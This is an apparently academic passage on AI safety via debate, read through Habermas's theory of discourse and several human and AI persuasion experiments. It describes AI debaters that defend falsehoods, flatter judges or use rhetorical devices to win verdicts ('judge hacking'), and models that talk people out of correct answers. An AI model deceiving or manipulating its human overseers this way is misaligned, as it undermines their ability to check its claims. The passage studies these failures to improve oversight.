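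Monti's claim about models' inner states has become stronger. In 2024 he wrote that a model's talk about its feelings does not reflect any subjective state "we know of". In 2026 he writes that models have no such states, but gives no separate argument for this. Readers who think the question is open will accept only the 2024 claim.

The example of the banned words conflates contesting a rule with being able to rewrite it. A chatbot can contest a rule, at least in words. If a user asks it to criticise its developer's guidelines, it can produce objections, some of them good. It cannot rewrite the guidelines by itself, but most employees can't rewrite their employer's rules either, and nobody concludes that they are not agents. Monti might answer that the chatbot's objections are only another performance, but then the example no longer supports his conclusion, because only someone who already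 accepts that conclusion would see the objections that way.

Some evidence supports the performance half of his claim. When Dönmez and Falenska compared persuasive arguments by people and language models, the models conveyed intentions such as sharing knowledge or building trust, often more than the people did, and crowd workers consistently preferred what the models wrote. Neither this result nor a debate transcript, however thoughtful it sounds, can show whether the models have any such intentions.

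Monti's view also complicates the charge that the debaters act strategically, because a strategic actor needs ends of its own. If debaters have none, "playing to win" means that training selected their outputs for their effect on the verdict, and the only actors are people. The designers want the judge to find the right answer and tell her how the game works, so they may be acting communicatively towards her, using the debaters as instruments. On this view the debaters are still not in discourse with each other, but they also can't wrong the judge by being insincere.

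### The courtroom as a reply

The best reply available to a proponent of the restoration reading is to compare debaters to lawyers. Lawyers do most of what the critic objects to in debaters: they argue for whoever hires them, want to win, and do not expect to convert opposing counsel. Yet trials are one of the main ways societies settle disputes by argument. If a trial can count as a form of discourse despite its partisan speakers, perhaps a debate can too.

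Alexy supplied the theory for it. His special-case thesis holds that legal argument is a special case of general practical discourse, which is discourse about what people should do. Alexy's *La tesis del caso especial* (1999) gives three reasons:

1. Legal argument, like other argument about conduct, concerns what is required, forbidden or allowed.
2. People who argue about the law claim that what they say is correct.
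3. The case is special because they claim correctness within a particular legal order, with its statutes and precedents.

Critics had pointed to the unequal roles in criminal trials, time limits, and parties who often want a favourable judgment more than a just one. Alexy accepted these observations but thought they missed the point, because whatever the parties privately want, they present their arguments as correct and so claim that everyone would accept them under ideal conditions. Even a defendant who cares only about staying out of prison has to offer the court something that would count as a reason for anybody, rather than his own preference for acquittal. Alexy again made the claim to correctness one of his two main arguments in *The Special Case Thesis and the Dual Nature of Law* (2018).

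Habermas changed his view of trials more than once. In the early 1970s he classed them as strategic action, since the parties are trying to win. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) he dropped this view, credited Alexy with persuading him, and treated legal argument as a special case of practical discourse, although court procedure allows for the parties' wish to succeed. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) he rejected this special-case thesis, partly because he thought it made legal argument a subset of moral argument. Alexy replied that he had meant practical discourse more widely, to include a community's values and the choice of means to an end. Eriksen also criticises the thesis in *Democratic or jurist made law?*, arguing that it blurs the difference between making laws and applying them.

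That dispute concerns law and morality, and Habermas's doubts about the thesis did not extend to partisan speakers. In a passage of *Between Facts and Norms* that Alexy quotes, Habermas says that the parties contribute to a discourse that, from the judge's perspective, helps produce an impartial judgment. According to Feteris, Habermas also holds that the parties may deal with the law strategically within limits set by codes of procedure. He therefore allows what the proponent most needs, that self-interested arguments can serve an impartial judgment, though he says this about courts and only from the judge's standpoint.

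Feteris also describes a reason for valuing legal procedure, and it fits the restoration reading well. In everyday moral argument, differences in power and competence often affect the result, and people usually have motives besides the search for truth. Habermas thought legal procedure could make up for some of these weaknesses. A proponent of debate can likewise present it as an institution that helps people argue under conditions far from ideal.

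The special-case thesis would have to be adapted to AI debate, because it concerns arguments about what people should do, and most questions in debate experiments are about facts. But debaters do present their answers as correct, and Habermas recognised a theoretical discourse for disputed claims to truth as well as practical discourse. The proponent could therefore call AI debate a special case of theoretical discourse. This extension belongs to the restoration reading, and neither Alexy nor Habermas proposed it.

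### Where the courtroom comparison fails

The legal theorist Ulfrid Neumann objected that Alexy's account reduces the parties to sources of information. If one participant decides and everyone else only supplies material, Neumann argued, the procedure is a monologue. Alexy answered that a court that wants to decide correctly has to hear all the arguments. It must then justify its judgment to the parties and the public, and its reasons are subject to further argument in higher courts and among lawyers. He held that these conditions together are enough to interpret a trial as discourse.

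In AI debate, as in a trial, the judge hears both sides, but debate has few of a trial's other safeguards. In the basic game, the judge gives a verdict or a probability without having to justify it, and the losing debater cannot appeal. Neumann's objection therefore applies much more strongly to debate than to a trial.

Irving and colleagues compared the judge to jurors, who often return a verdict without giving reasons, whereas Alexy's defence relies on a court that has to explain its decisions. To use that defence, a proponent of debate would have to change the game so that the judge gives reasons and those reasons can be reviewed. This would not be difficult, since the judge could write down why she sided with one debater, and a second judge could hear objections to her explanation.

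Court procedure also restricts what advocates may do. Lawyers generally may not knowingly tell the court something false, and rules of evidence exclude much material that the other side cannot test. Courts also separate arguing from testifying. Witnesses speak under oath and face cross-examination, and in some countries an expert witness's duty to the court overrides any loyalty to the party paying the fee. An AI debater both argues and testifies, for example when it tells the homeowner that a crack of this shape usually means a moving foundation. It has an advocate's incentive to win but is not bound by an expert's duties. Some experiments let the judge verify quotations, which works like a rule of evidence, but this does not cover statements that rest on a debater's general knowledge.

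AI debate also lacks a burden of proof, which Feteris lists among the things that secure impartiality in Habermas's account of courts. A judge in an AI debate usually picks whichever side seems more likely to be right, while a court can find that a party has failed to prove its case. The homeowner might well want such a rule, because wrongly believing the wall is safe could get someone hurt, while wrongly believing it is unsafe means paying for a surveyor. She could require the system arguing that the wall is safe to prove its case, and call the surveyor if the debate is undecided.

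Designers could copy most of these features, but not the roughly equal reasoning ability of judge and advocates. Judges are usually experienced lawyers, so although the advocates know the case better, the judge can spot many bad legal arguments without help. AI debate is meant to help where the judge cannot do this. Courts come closest to the same difficulty when scientific experts disagree in front of people with no scientific training, and those cases are a better guide to AI debate than ordinary litigation. Even there, the experts are human, and other experts can follow and check their reasoning.

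Other differences matter less. Feteris lists four ways law restricts argument: it ties argument to existing law, limits the subjects people may raise, fixes who takes part and in what role, and sets deadlines. Habermas did not think these limits prevented legal argument from being a form of discourse, so a cap on the number of turns does not by itself disqualify an AI debate as discourse.

### Letting debaters choose a side or agree

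Experimenters chose the rule that forces some debaters to be insincere, and they could return to the original game, in which debaters pick their own answers. A debater that has worked out that the wall's foundation is moving could then say so. But the game would still reward winning rather than sincerity, so the debater would do best to choose whichever answer it expects to defend successfully. If the judge badly wants to hear that the wall is safe, that answer may be false.

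Letting debaters choose their sides may also remove the opposition that assigned sides guarantee, because two copies of a model will often give the same answer. The choice is itself evidence, and a judge may reason that such a capable system has probably picked correctly. She would then be trusting its authority instead of weighing its reasons. When sides are assigned at random, she can learn nothing from which system defends which answer, so she has to rely on what they say. The rule that violates Habermas's condition of sincerity therefore keeps one influence other than argument out of the verdict. Assigning sides also lets experimenters measure the truth advantage by having the same debater defend the correct answer and then the incorrect one.

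In a third design, one system proposes an answer and another acts as a critic that may object or agree. Suppose the critic gains 1 point if the judge upholds its objection, loses 1 point if she rejects it and gets nothing for agreeing. If it expects to succeed with probability *p*, an objection is worth

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

points on average. The critic then does better to agree whenever *p* is below one half. If a failed objection costs 3 points instead, the average becomes 4*p* − 3, and the critic should object only when *p* is above three quarters.

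Here a debater can concede, which brings the exchange closer to discourse. The concession is still strategic because *p* is the probability that the judge will uphold the objection, not that the answer is wrong. The critic has no incentive to raise a sound objection that the judge would fail to follow. A designer could reward the critic for being right, but only on questions whose answers someone already knows, and people most need debate for questions whose answers nobody knows.

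### What a contest can still give the judge

The objection defeats the claim that AI debate is discourse. Debaters with assigned sides and opposed rewards are not testing a claim together, and neither can give way to a better reason. Letting them choose sides or agree brings debate closer to discourse, but it still falls short because their rewards still depend on the verdict. If Monti is right about language models, no change to the rules could make it discourse.

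Habermas thought strategic action was sometimes acceptable. Deflem (1996), in *Law in Habermas's Theory of Communicative Action*, explains that Habermas accepted the coordination of the economy and the state administration by money and power, which spares people from agreeing about everything. He objected when money and power took over parts of life that depend on mutual understanding. A proponent can defend AI debate in similar terms, as a contest that people set up for a purpose and can discuss, criticise and change among themselves. It would be a mistake to treat the transcript as if two equals had talked the matter through and settled it.

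The weaker claim, that debate brings reasons to light, survives this objection. A record of subsidence two doors down is evidence about the homeowner's wall no matter who produces it or what reward they get. A debater's motive matters more when she has to take its word for something, so this defence is strongest where she can check the evidence herself.

In his 2024 paper, Monti suggested that people can act as proxies for what AI systems write by taking responsibility for a claim. The homeowner would do this if she told her neighbour that the foundation was moving. He could ask how she knew, and she would owe him reasons. That conversation could be discourse in Habermas's sense, even though the reasons came from a debate between AI systems. But she could defend her claim only if she had understood why one system won.

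## The objection that judges reward rhetoric

The homeowner may have sided with the winning system because it sounded more expert, wrote more or flattered her, rather than because its reasons convinced her. A critic can grant that debate brings good reasons to light and still raise this objection. It is about the judge, and it would apply even if both debaters were sincere.

Plato gave this objection its classic form in the *Gorgias*, a dialogue from the early fourth century BC. The orator Gorgias boasts that if he and a doctor argued before a city's assembly over which of them should be appointed as its doctor, he would win. Socrates gets him to admit that the orator would win only before people who know nothing about medicine. With that audience, a speaker who is also ignorant of medicine persuades better than a doctor. Later Socrates imagines a pastry cook prosecuting a doctor before a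 jury of children. The cook lists the doctor's bitter drinks and painful cuts, and the doctor cannot convince the children that these were for their health.

The doctor in these contests is much like the opposing debater in AI debate. He knows the truth and can reply, yet he loses. Gorgias says he also used his skill to help his brother, who was a doctor. When patients refused medicine or surgery, Gorgias talked them into it. They made the right choice, but he could have persuaded them to take a quack's remedy the same way. By Habermas's standard, a judge persuaded like this would not have been moved by the better argument, even if the verdict was correct.

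### Whether people are good enough as judges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving, one of the designers of debate, and the philosopher Amanda Askell treated the judge's ability as an open empirical question. They described debate as an amplifier. It could lead to less biased verdicts if the judge gives up a bias when someone points it out. But if the judge welcomes any statement that fits the bias, debate could make the judge more biased, and a debater would then do best by appealing to that bias.

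This suggested to them that debate might work only with judges above some threshold of ability. They called this only an intuition. The threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many. They also didn't claim to know whether people are above or below the threshold, so they wanted experiments.

Adding judges does not solve the problem. Irving and Askell point out that, by Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote is more accurate than a single judge if the judges are slightly better than chance, and less accurate if they are slightly worse. If 101 judges decide independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time when each is right 40% of the time because the same trick works on most of them.

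They also warned that an experiment could make debate look better than it is. If experimenters picked debaters at random, honesty might win only because nobody had yet learned to lie well. Human liars might also give themselves away in ways that an AI debater would not, for example by taking longer to answer.

### Why an equal opponent may not help

A proponent of the restoration reading can reply that Plato's doctor lost because he was a poor speaker. AI debate would replace him with a debater who knows medicine and speaks as well as the orator. If both sides are equally eloquent, their eloquence should cancel out, and the judge should decide based on their reasons.

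The trouble is that charm takes up room that evidence could have used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each debater has ten sentences and the homeowner starts at 50%. Each sentence of evidence for the correct answer moves her 3 percentage points towards it. Evidence for the wrong answer is weaker and moves her only 1 point per sentence. A flattering sentence moves her 4 points towards whichever debater wrote it. Her final probability for the correct answer is then:

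| | Liar uses evidence | Liar uses flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater uses evidence | 70% | 40% |
| Honest debater uses flattery | 80% | 50% |

Each debater does better by flattering the judge, whatever the other does. If both flatter, the effects cancel out and she ends where she began. She would have reached 70% if both had kept to the evidence, but the honest debater does worse by keeping to it while the liar flatters. If a flattering sentence is worth only 2 points, the honest debater does better with evidence, the liar still flatters, and she ends at 60%. The debaters are equally skilled in both cases, so the difference comes from how much weight the judge gives to evidence compared with flattery, and matching the debaters doesn't change that.

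Judge hacking means winning verdicts by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Training could encourage it, since the reward depends on the verdict. Some experimenters explicitly ask for rhetoric. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to combine logical reasoning with "persuasive rhetoric" and reminded them that winning was the primary objective.

The designers reply that the opponent can expose manipulation. In the invented example, if one sentence exposing the flattery cancelled all ten flattering sentences, the honest debater could use the other nine for evidence and bring the homeowner to 77%. But she has to believe the accusation, and a liar can just as easily accuse an honest opponent of manipulation.

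The opponent also has to know what the judge is thinking. Irving and Askell tried an informal debate between experts about a question in theoretical computer science, with a layperson as judge. The layperson misunderstood the question and believed the expert who was lying. The honest expert did not notice the misunderstanding, so never corrected it, though this would have been easy. In their next attempt, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout.

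### How far a single AI adviser can move people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI system changed people's minds more than ordinary participants, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, or elite debaters did. The researchers then gave 43 of the elite debaters a coaching tool built around the same AI, which reduced the AI's lead from about 6 percentage points to 4.1. When the researchers also limited the AI to the speed and message length of human debaters, it did no better than the coached group. Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from writing more text faster, which a debate's word limit can prevent.

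Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested which techniques persuade. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a set position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after. For each conversation, the researchers randomly picked one of eight instructions for the model. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the bare instruction.

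People moved most when they heard evidence, which looks encouraging for debate, but the evidence was often wrong. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehood itself does not seem to have made the claims more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of false claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. People seem to have responded to the amount of apparent evidence, whether or not it was true.

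An opponent could help by contradicting the false claims. In the most persuasive set-ups, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which roughly 30% were inaccurate. Six or seven falsehoods are a lot to answer under a word limit, but the task would be easier under Irving and colleagues' rule that a debater can win by showing that one of the opponent's points is flawed. Hackenburg and colleagues studied political opinions, however, so they could not measure whether people ended up closer to a correct answer.

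Jones, Wong and colleagues used 30 questions about science, logic and probability in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered the questions, discussed five of them with an adviser by text, and then answered those five again. The adviser argued for whichever answer the experimenters had assigned.

In one of their four experiments, a language model argued for the wrong answer to a final question that participants had already answered correctly and with high confidence. When participants had received no feedback on the four earlier questions, a model that had been wrong on all four talked 48% of them out of the correct answer. A model that had been right on all four persuaded 38%, which was not a significant difference. When participants learned the correct answer after each question, the model that was always wrong persuaded only 21%.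 The judge in a real AI debate would rarely get such feedback.

Another experiment compared the language model GPT-5 with human advisers. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded people 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, compared with 65% and 33% for human advisers. The truth advantage, meaning how much easier it is to win when defending the correct answer, was therefore 15 percentage points for GPT-5 and 32 for people. The difference between these gaps was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.27), so the evidence that language models have a smaller truth advantage is tentative, but it fits what Khan and colleagues saw with consultants optimised to persuade.

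Part of the human advantage may come from people's difficulty in arguing for what they think is false. When human advisers had to argue against their own earlier answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was true and only 26% if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, the rates were 56% and 43%. Irving and Askell foresaw a similar problem with human liars. Experiments with human debaters may therefore overstate the advantage of arguing for the truth when the debaters are AI systems.

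The truth advantage also depended on the listener's confidence. Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments and estimated that language models had a truth advantage of about 1 percentage point with people who were 50% confident in their first answer, and about 17 points with people who were 90% confident. The homeowner knows little about walls, so would be near the lower figure. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

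One result is more favourable to the restoration reading. When participants received only a message stating which answer was correct, it worked no better for true answers than for false ones (25% against 32%). In conversations without feedback, the model succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 48% with false ones. Having to give reasons seems to make a falsehood harder to defend, even without an opponent. However, each adviser in those conversations was either always right or always wrong, so the effect of truth is hard to separate from the effect of the adviser's earlier conduct.

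### Rhetorical devices in 68 detective debates

The most direct test of the objection with human judges is *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). Language models argued about who was guilty in four short detective stories with known solutions. One debater accused the culprit, and the other an innocent suspect. In one story, Fiona Duncan has stolen a diamond necklace, and marks from her pointed heels in the carpet give her away. The innocent suspect is Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has pockets large enough to hide the necklace.

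Each debate had six turns. The debaters began by describing the case, each choosing facts that suited its side, then argued for their accusations and finally rebutted each other. They could interpret the facts of the story but not invent any. The judges read only the debate, not the story.

Liu and colleagues first produced an ordinary debate for each story. They then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to include one of four rhetorical devices. Each device went to the right side in some debates and the wrong side in others, in two versions each. With four stories, this gave

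4 × (1 + 4 devices × 2 sides × 2 versions) = 68 debates.

Giving the devices to both sides separates the effect of rhetoric from the effect of being right. If only liars had used jargon, a judge who trusted jargon would have looked the same as a judge who could not follow the case.

The researchers recruited 400 people online and excluded 31 for reading too fast or failing a simple question about the story. The remaining 369 each judged one debate and received a small bonus if they picked the side that accused the real culprit. Verdicts shifted towards the side with the device by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

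| Device | What the debater did | Shift towards that side |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one fact from its opening and measured later evidence against it | 9.2 points |
| Fallacies | Relied on one of seven errors, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points |
| Jargon | Described ordinary evidence in legal or forensic-sounding terms | 7.2 points |
| Length | Added another supporting reason and more detail | 11.1 points |

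None of the four shifts was statistically significant on its own. Only about 75 people judged debates with each device, so the estimates are imprecise. The experiment gives no good reason to think that one device works better than another.

The 8.6 points measure the shift from a hypothetical neutral debate, which is half the effect of moving the device from one side to the other. In the researchers' statistical model, the side that spoke first won 69.3% of verdicts when it had the device and 52.0% when its opponent had it, a difference of about 17 points.

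Most judges did not notice which side had used a rhetorical device. Of those who had read a debate with a device, 55% reported some biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who had read a debate without one. Only 30% correctly named the side that had used the device. They had sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This may mean that spotting a device helps people resist it. But judges were asked about bias after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

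Judges who identified the side were no more accurate about the culprit (52% against 51%). This is unsurprising, because the devices favoured the right side about as often as the wrong one. Someone who distrusts a debater for using jargon will sometimes reject a true answer, as Gorgias's patients would have done if they had ignored him for being a showman. Judges need to recognise the better argument as well as resist rhetoric.

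### Problems with the detective experiment

Liu and colleagues kept the opposing debater's turns unchanged from the ordinary debate, so that debater could not expose the rhetorical devices. If one side described a few marks in a carpet as forensic trace evidence, its opponent could not reply that they were just marks. The experiment shows that letting judges hear an opposing case was not enough to neutralise the devices, but it does not test whether exposing them would have been.

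The researchers also had six language models screen each debate with a device before any person saw it. They kept the debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the side with the device and none changed the other way, and otherwise generated it again. The 8.6 points were therefore measured with rhetoric that had already worked on an AI judge, and ordinary jargon or padding might have less effect. But training debaters to win would also select for effective rhetoric, and the debaters might find better devices than these four. Liu and colleagues told their models which devices to use and did not study whether debaters would learn them through training.

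Length, which had the largest estimated effect, is a doubtful example of rhetoric. The longer argument contained another relevant reason, supported by facts from the story, and a judge persuaded by an additional good reason meets Habermas's standard. Anchoring is debatable too, since the most important fact in a case may deserve repeating. Jargon and fallacies are the clearest examples of rhetoric, because neither gives the judge any more reason to believe the accusation. Their estimated effects were the two smallest, at about 7 points each.

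The results for speaking order are harder to interpret. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to order, because that side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. But each story was debated in only one order, so the second pair of stories may have been harder to judge. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair and 51% and 29% in the second. Running each debate in both orders, as Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018, would have separated the effect of order from the difficulty of the stories.

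Another difficulty is that having a device visibly helped only the second speaker. The first speaker won 70.8% of verdicts when neither side had a device and 66.9% when it had one. The second speaker's share rose from 29.2% to 50.3% when it had one. Rhetoric may help mainly the side that is behind, but the difference could also be chance, since only 72 people judged the debates without devices.

The figures for the two speaking orders imply that these judges were right about 52% of the time, little better than guessing, and accuracy was much the same in the debates without devices. Liu and colleagues made the stories difficult on purpose by choosing as the innocent suspect the person whom readers of the original story had been most inclined to blame. No judges worked without a debate, so the experiment cannot show whether debate helped. When people cannot tell which case is better, a small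 influence may be enough to decide the verdict. Jones and colleagues similarly found that single advisers could lead unsure people to a false answer about as easily as to a true one. Rhetoric might matter less where the evidence is clearer, but AI debate is intended for judges who find the evidence hard to assess.

Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges checklists that direct them to the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Most of this difference came from the necklace story, where the heel marks pointed to the thief. There, judges who cited physical evidence were right 85% of the time and the others 25%. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. Across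 all four stories, judges who relied on physical evidence still chose the side with the device 69% of the time.

A checklist can also miss bad reasoning that is presented well. Before the experiment, an AI judge scored both sides of every debate on a list of criteria that included logic, evidence and responsiveness. The researchers kept a debate only if both sides scored at least 27 out of 30, and every side that argued with deliberate fallacies passed.

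## Experiments in which only the debaters have read the text

If judges mainly reward rhetoric, their verdicts should get worse as debaters improve. Irving and colleagues claim, however, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, so the honest debater should gain more as both improve. Most tests of whether more skilled debaters make verdicts more accurate use a story that the debaters have read and the judge has not.

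The stories come from QuALITY, a public set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Most are science fiction of about 5,000 words, so general knowledge doesn't help a judge much. Experimenters usually pick questions that most people get wrong after looking at the story for 45 seconds but that careful readers get right. They keep two of the four answers, the correct one and the wrong one that readers found most tempting.

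In the later experiments, software also checks that quoted words appear in the story and marks them for the judge. A debater can still quote selectively, but can't pass off invented lines as the author's.

### One or two rounds of written argument

The first results were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for correct and incorrect answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters, plus up to three excerpts from the story, and writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 online workers. They had 90 seconds for each question and could look at the story during that time, so the text was available but hard to use.

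Some judges had only the story, some also had the excerpts, and some had the arguments as well. Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the excerpts. Adding the arguments brought no clear benefit. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments. Parrish and colleagues suspected the format was at fault, because the two writers had worked independently, without answering each other.

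*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) tested this explanation by adding a round of counter-arguments. In one of the stories, an alien ship has trapped a group of people, and the question is what the ship is mainly concerned with. The correct answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the tempting wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. One writer argued that requiring undamaged passengers is typical of bounty hunters. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

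This time the researchers tried out 32 judges and kept the better half. The judges answered each question twice, once after each round, with up to five minutes per answer. Judges who saw excerpts but no arguments were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also read arguments were right 72.8% of the time after the first round and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. Wrong answers rose from about 17% to 21%, and judges abstained on the rest. None of these differences was statistically significant. The arguments also made no significant difference when the researchers gave judges a larger reward for abstaining if unsure.

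Michael and colleagues later suggested several reasons for the failure. Judges who can skim the story may learn more from it than from the arguments. The judges also could not ask questions, and a debater who knows the exchange will end after one reply has less reason to avoid claims that an opponent could refute later.

### Debaters from a university team

Michael and colleagues therefore hid the story completely and let the judge decide when to stop. Their 19 participants worked as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six were members of the research group, and one was a master's student with experience of Jewish legal argument. Each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, and then they took turns. Each turn allowed 750 characters, of which 250 could be verified quotations. The judge could question either debater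 between rounds. The researchers also ran sessions in which the language model GPT-4 played the debaters or the consultant.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

With human debaters, debate beat consultancy by 10 percentage points (*p* = 0.04). The result is only just significant, with a *p*-value of 0.049 when the researchers allowed for differences between judges. They also introduced consultancy several months after the first debates, so the two conditions did not run fully in parallel.

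Debate did better than consultancy even though human debaters showed the judge less of the story, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8% for human consultants. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer could supply plenty of genuine quotations and leave out the one that mattered, and these consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Under the scoring rule, which deducts points for extra rounds, judges averaged −1.24 in human consultancies and −0.89 in human debates. A judge who put 50% on each answer and stopped at once would have scored −1.

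The table also gives some evidence about the effect of skill. Judges were more accurate with trained human debaters than with GPT-4 in debate (84% against 78%), but less accurate in consultancy (74% against 80%). Michael and colleagues took this as a sign that skill helps the judge when there is an opponent and harms her when there isn't. The pattern fits Irving and colleagues' claim, but neither difference was statistically significant, and GPT-4 differed from the students in more than skill. In its debates, 35% of the text it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges of GPT-4 consultancies were right 87% of the time in those cases, but only 74% of the time when it defended the correct answer.

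The researchers then reread the roughly two dozen human debates in which the judge had chosen wrongly, and noted every cause they could find. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round. They blamed rhetoric and style in only 8%, or about two debates. This is somewhat reassuring, given that rhetorical devices did shift verdicts in the detective experiment. However, the 8% may be too low, because someone who knows the answer can easily spot a missing quotation but may not be able to tell from a transcript that a confident tone swayed the judge.

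At least one honest debater decided that lying was the best way to defend the correct answer. This is what one would expect from the objection from strategic action, since a debater can defend the truth without being sincere.

### Language models as debaters

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models, mainly GPT-4-Turbo, and got much better results from them than Michael and colleagues had. Two copies of the model argued for three rounds, writing at the same time, with up to 150 words each per round. A consultant had 300 words per round, so that judges read similar amounts in both conditions.

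To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers used best-of-16 selection. The model wrote 16 drafts of every argument, and another copy of the model that had not seen the story picked the draft most likely to convince a judge. This procedure never uses the correct answer, so the researchers could also apply it to questions nobody knows how to answer.

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 human judges through an annotation company and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week, the judges practised on 24 easier questions and learned the correct answers afterwards. In the second week, they judged 24 hard questions without feedback. The researchers then kept 21 judges, dropping those who often disagreed with the others or explained their verdicts badly. They deliberately ignored accuracy when selecting judges, because in real oversight nobody would have the correct answers to check them against.

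The researchers tried two ways of teaching the judges to report their confidence honestly. They first used a score that rewarded well-calibrated confidence, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time. Many judges found the score confusing and believed they could maximise it by always being as confident as possible, so the researchers replaced it with an online calibration exercise.

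In the main test, the 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

| Condition | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The firmest result is that human judges were 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The difference was significant both when judges could ask questions (*p* = 0.048) and when they only read a finished transcript (*p* = 0.001). The 28-point lead over judges without any help is less exact, because the researchers measured the unaided judges' 60% accuracy on a separate set of 24 questions. Guessing would give 50%, and an AI judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and reading.

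Even a consultant who was wrong half the time seems to have helped people a lot. Much of the improvement over guessing therefore came from hearing someone who had read the story and could quote it. Adding an opponent accounted for the last 10 points.

The human judges were also fairly good at estimating how likely they were to be right, though they tended to be underconfident, whereas the AI judges were overconfident. The people gave 65% of their debate verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. In the earlier experiment with human debaters, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. Calibration matters to someone like the homeowner, who can call a surveyor if the debate leaves her in doubt.

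Accuracy in debates also rose, to between 95% and 98%, when Khan and colleagues combined up to six people's verdicts on the same question and gave confident judges more weight. This fits the jury theorem that Irving and Askell cited, by which pooling raises accuracy when judges are usually right on their own, as these were. The result is little evidence about untrained judges, who might fall below the threshold that Irving and Askell had in mind.

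### An Elo rating for debaters

To find out whether more persuasive debaters help the truth, Khan and colleagues needed a measure of persuasiveness that did not depend on who was right. They borrowed the Elo rating from chess, which turns the difference between two players' ratings into a prediction of how often each will win. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win a share of verdicts equal to

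1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

Debaters with equal ratings should each win half the time. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the two debaters in each match argued every question twice and swapped answers in between.

The researchers then looked up the correct answers and gave each debater two more ratings, one for its performance when defending the correct answer and one for its performance when defending the wrong answer. The difference between these two ratings is its truth advantage. If a debater argues against a copy of itself, the truth advantage predicts judge accuracy. With an advantage of 100 points, the correct side should win

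1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 64%

of the time. With an advantage of 200 points, it should win about 76% of the time. Three invented debaters show why this differs from persuasiveness:

| Debater | Rating when right | Rating when wrong | Truth advantage | Predicted judge accuracy against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | −50 | 100 | 64% |
| B | 200 | 0 | 200 | 76% |
| C | 225 | 175 | 50 | 57% |

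B is more persuasive than A, and a judge does better after hearing two copies of B than two copies of A. C is the most persuasive, but the judge does worst with it because it defends falsehoods almost as well as truths. The mathematics allows real debaters to resemble C, so we need experiments to find out whether they resemble B.

Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. They built the debaters from several language models and varied how much each one selected among drafts or revised after criticism. The more persuasive debaters gained a larger advantage from arguing for the correct answer. When each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, the judge was more accurate for debaters with higher persuasiveness ratings. Accuracy also rose with debater rating when two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, acted as judges,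 though they were less accurate overall.

### What the title finding rests on

The evidence for the title's claim that more persuasive language models lead to more truthful answers comes mainly from this tournament and the matches between copies. In both, the judges were AI models, and the debaters could show them verified quotations from a story the judges could not read.

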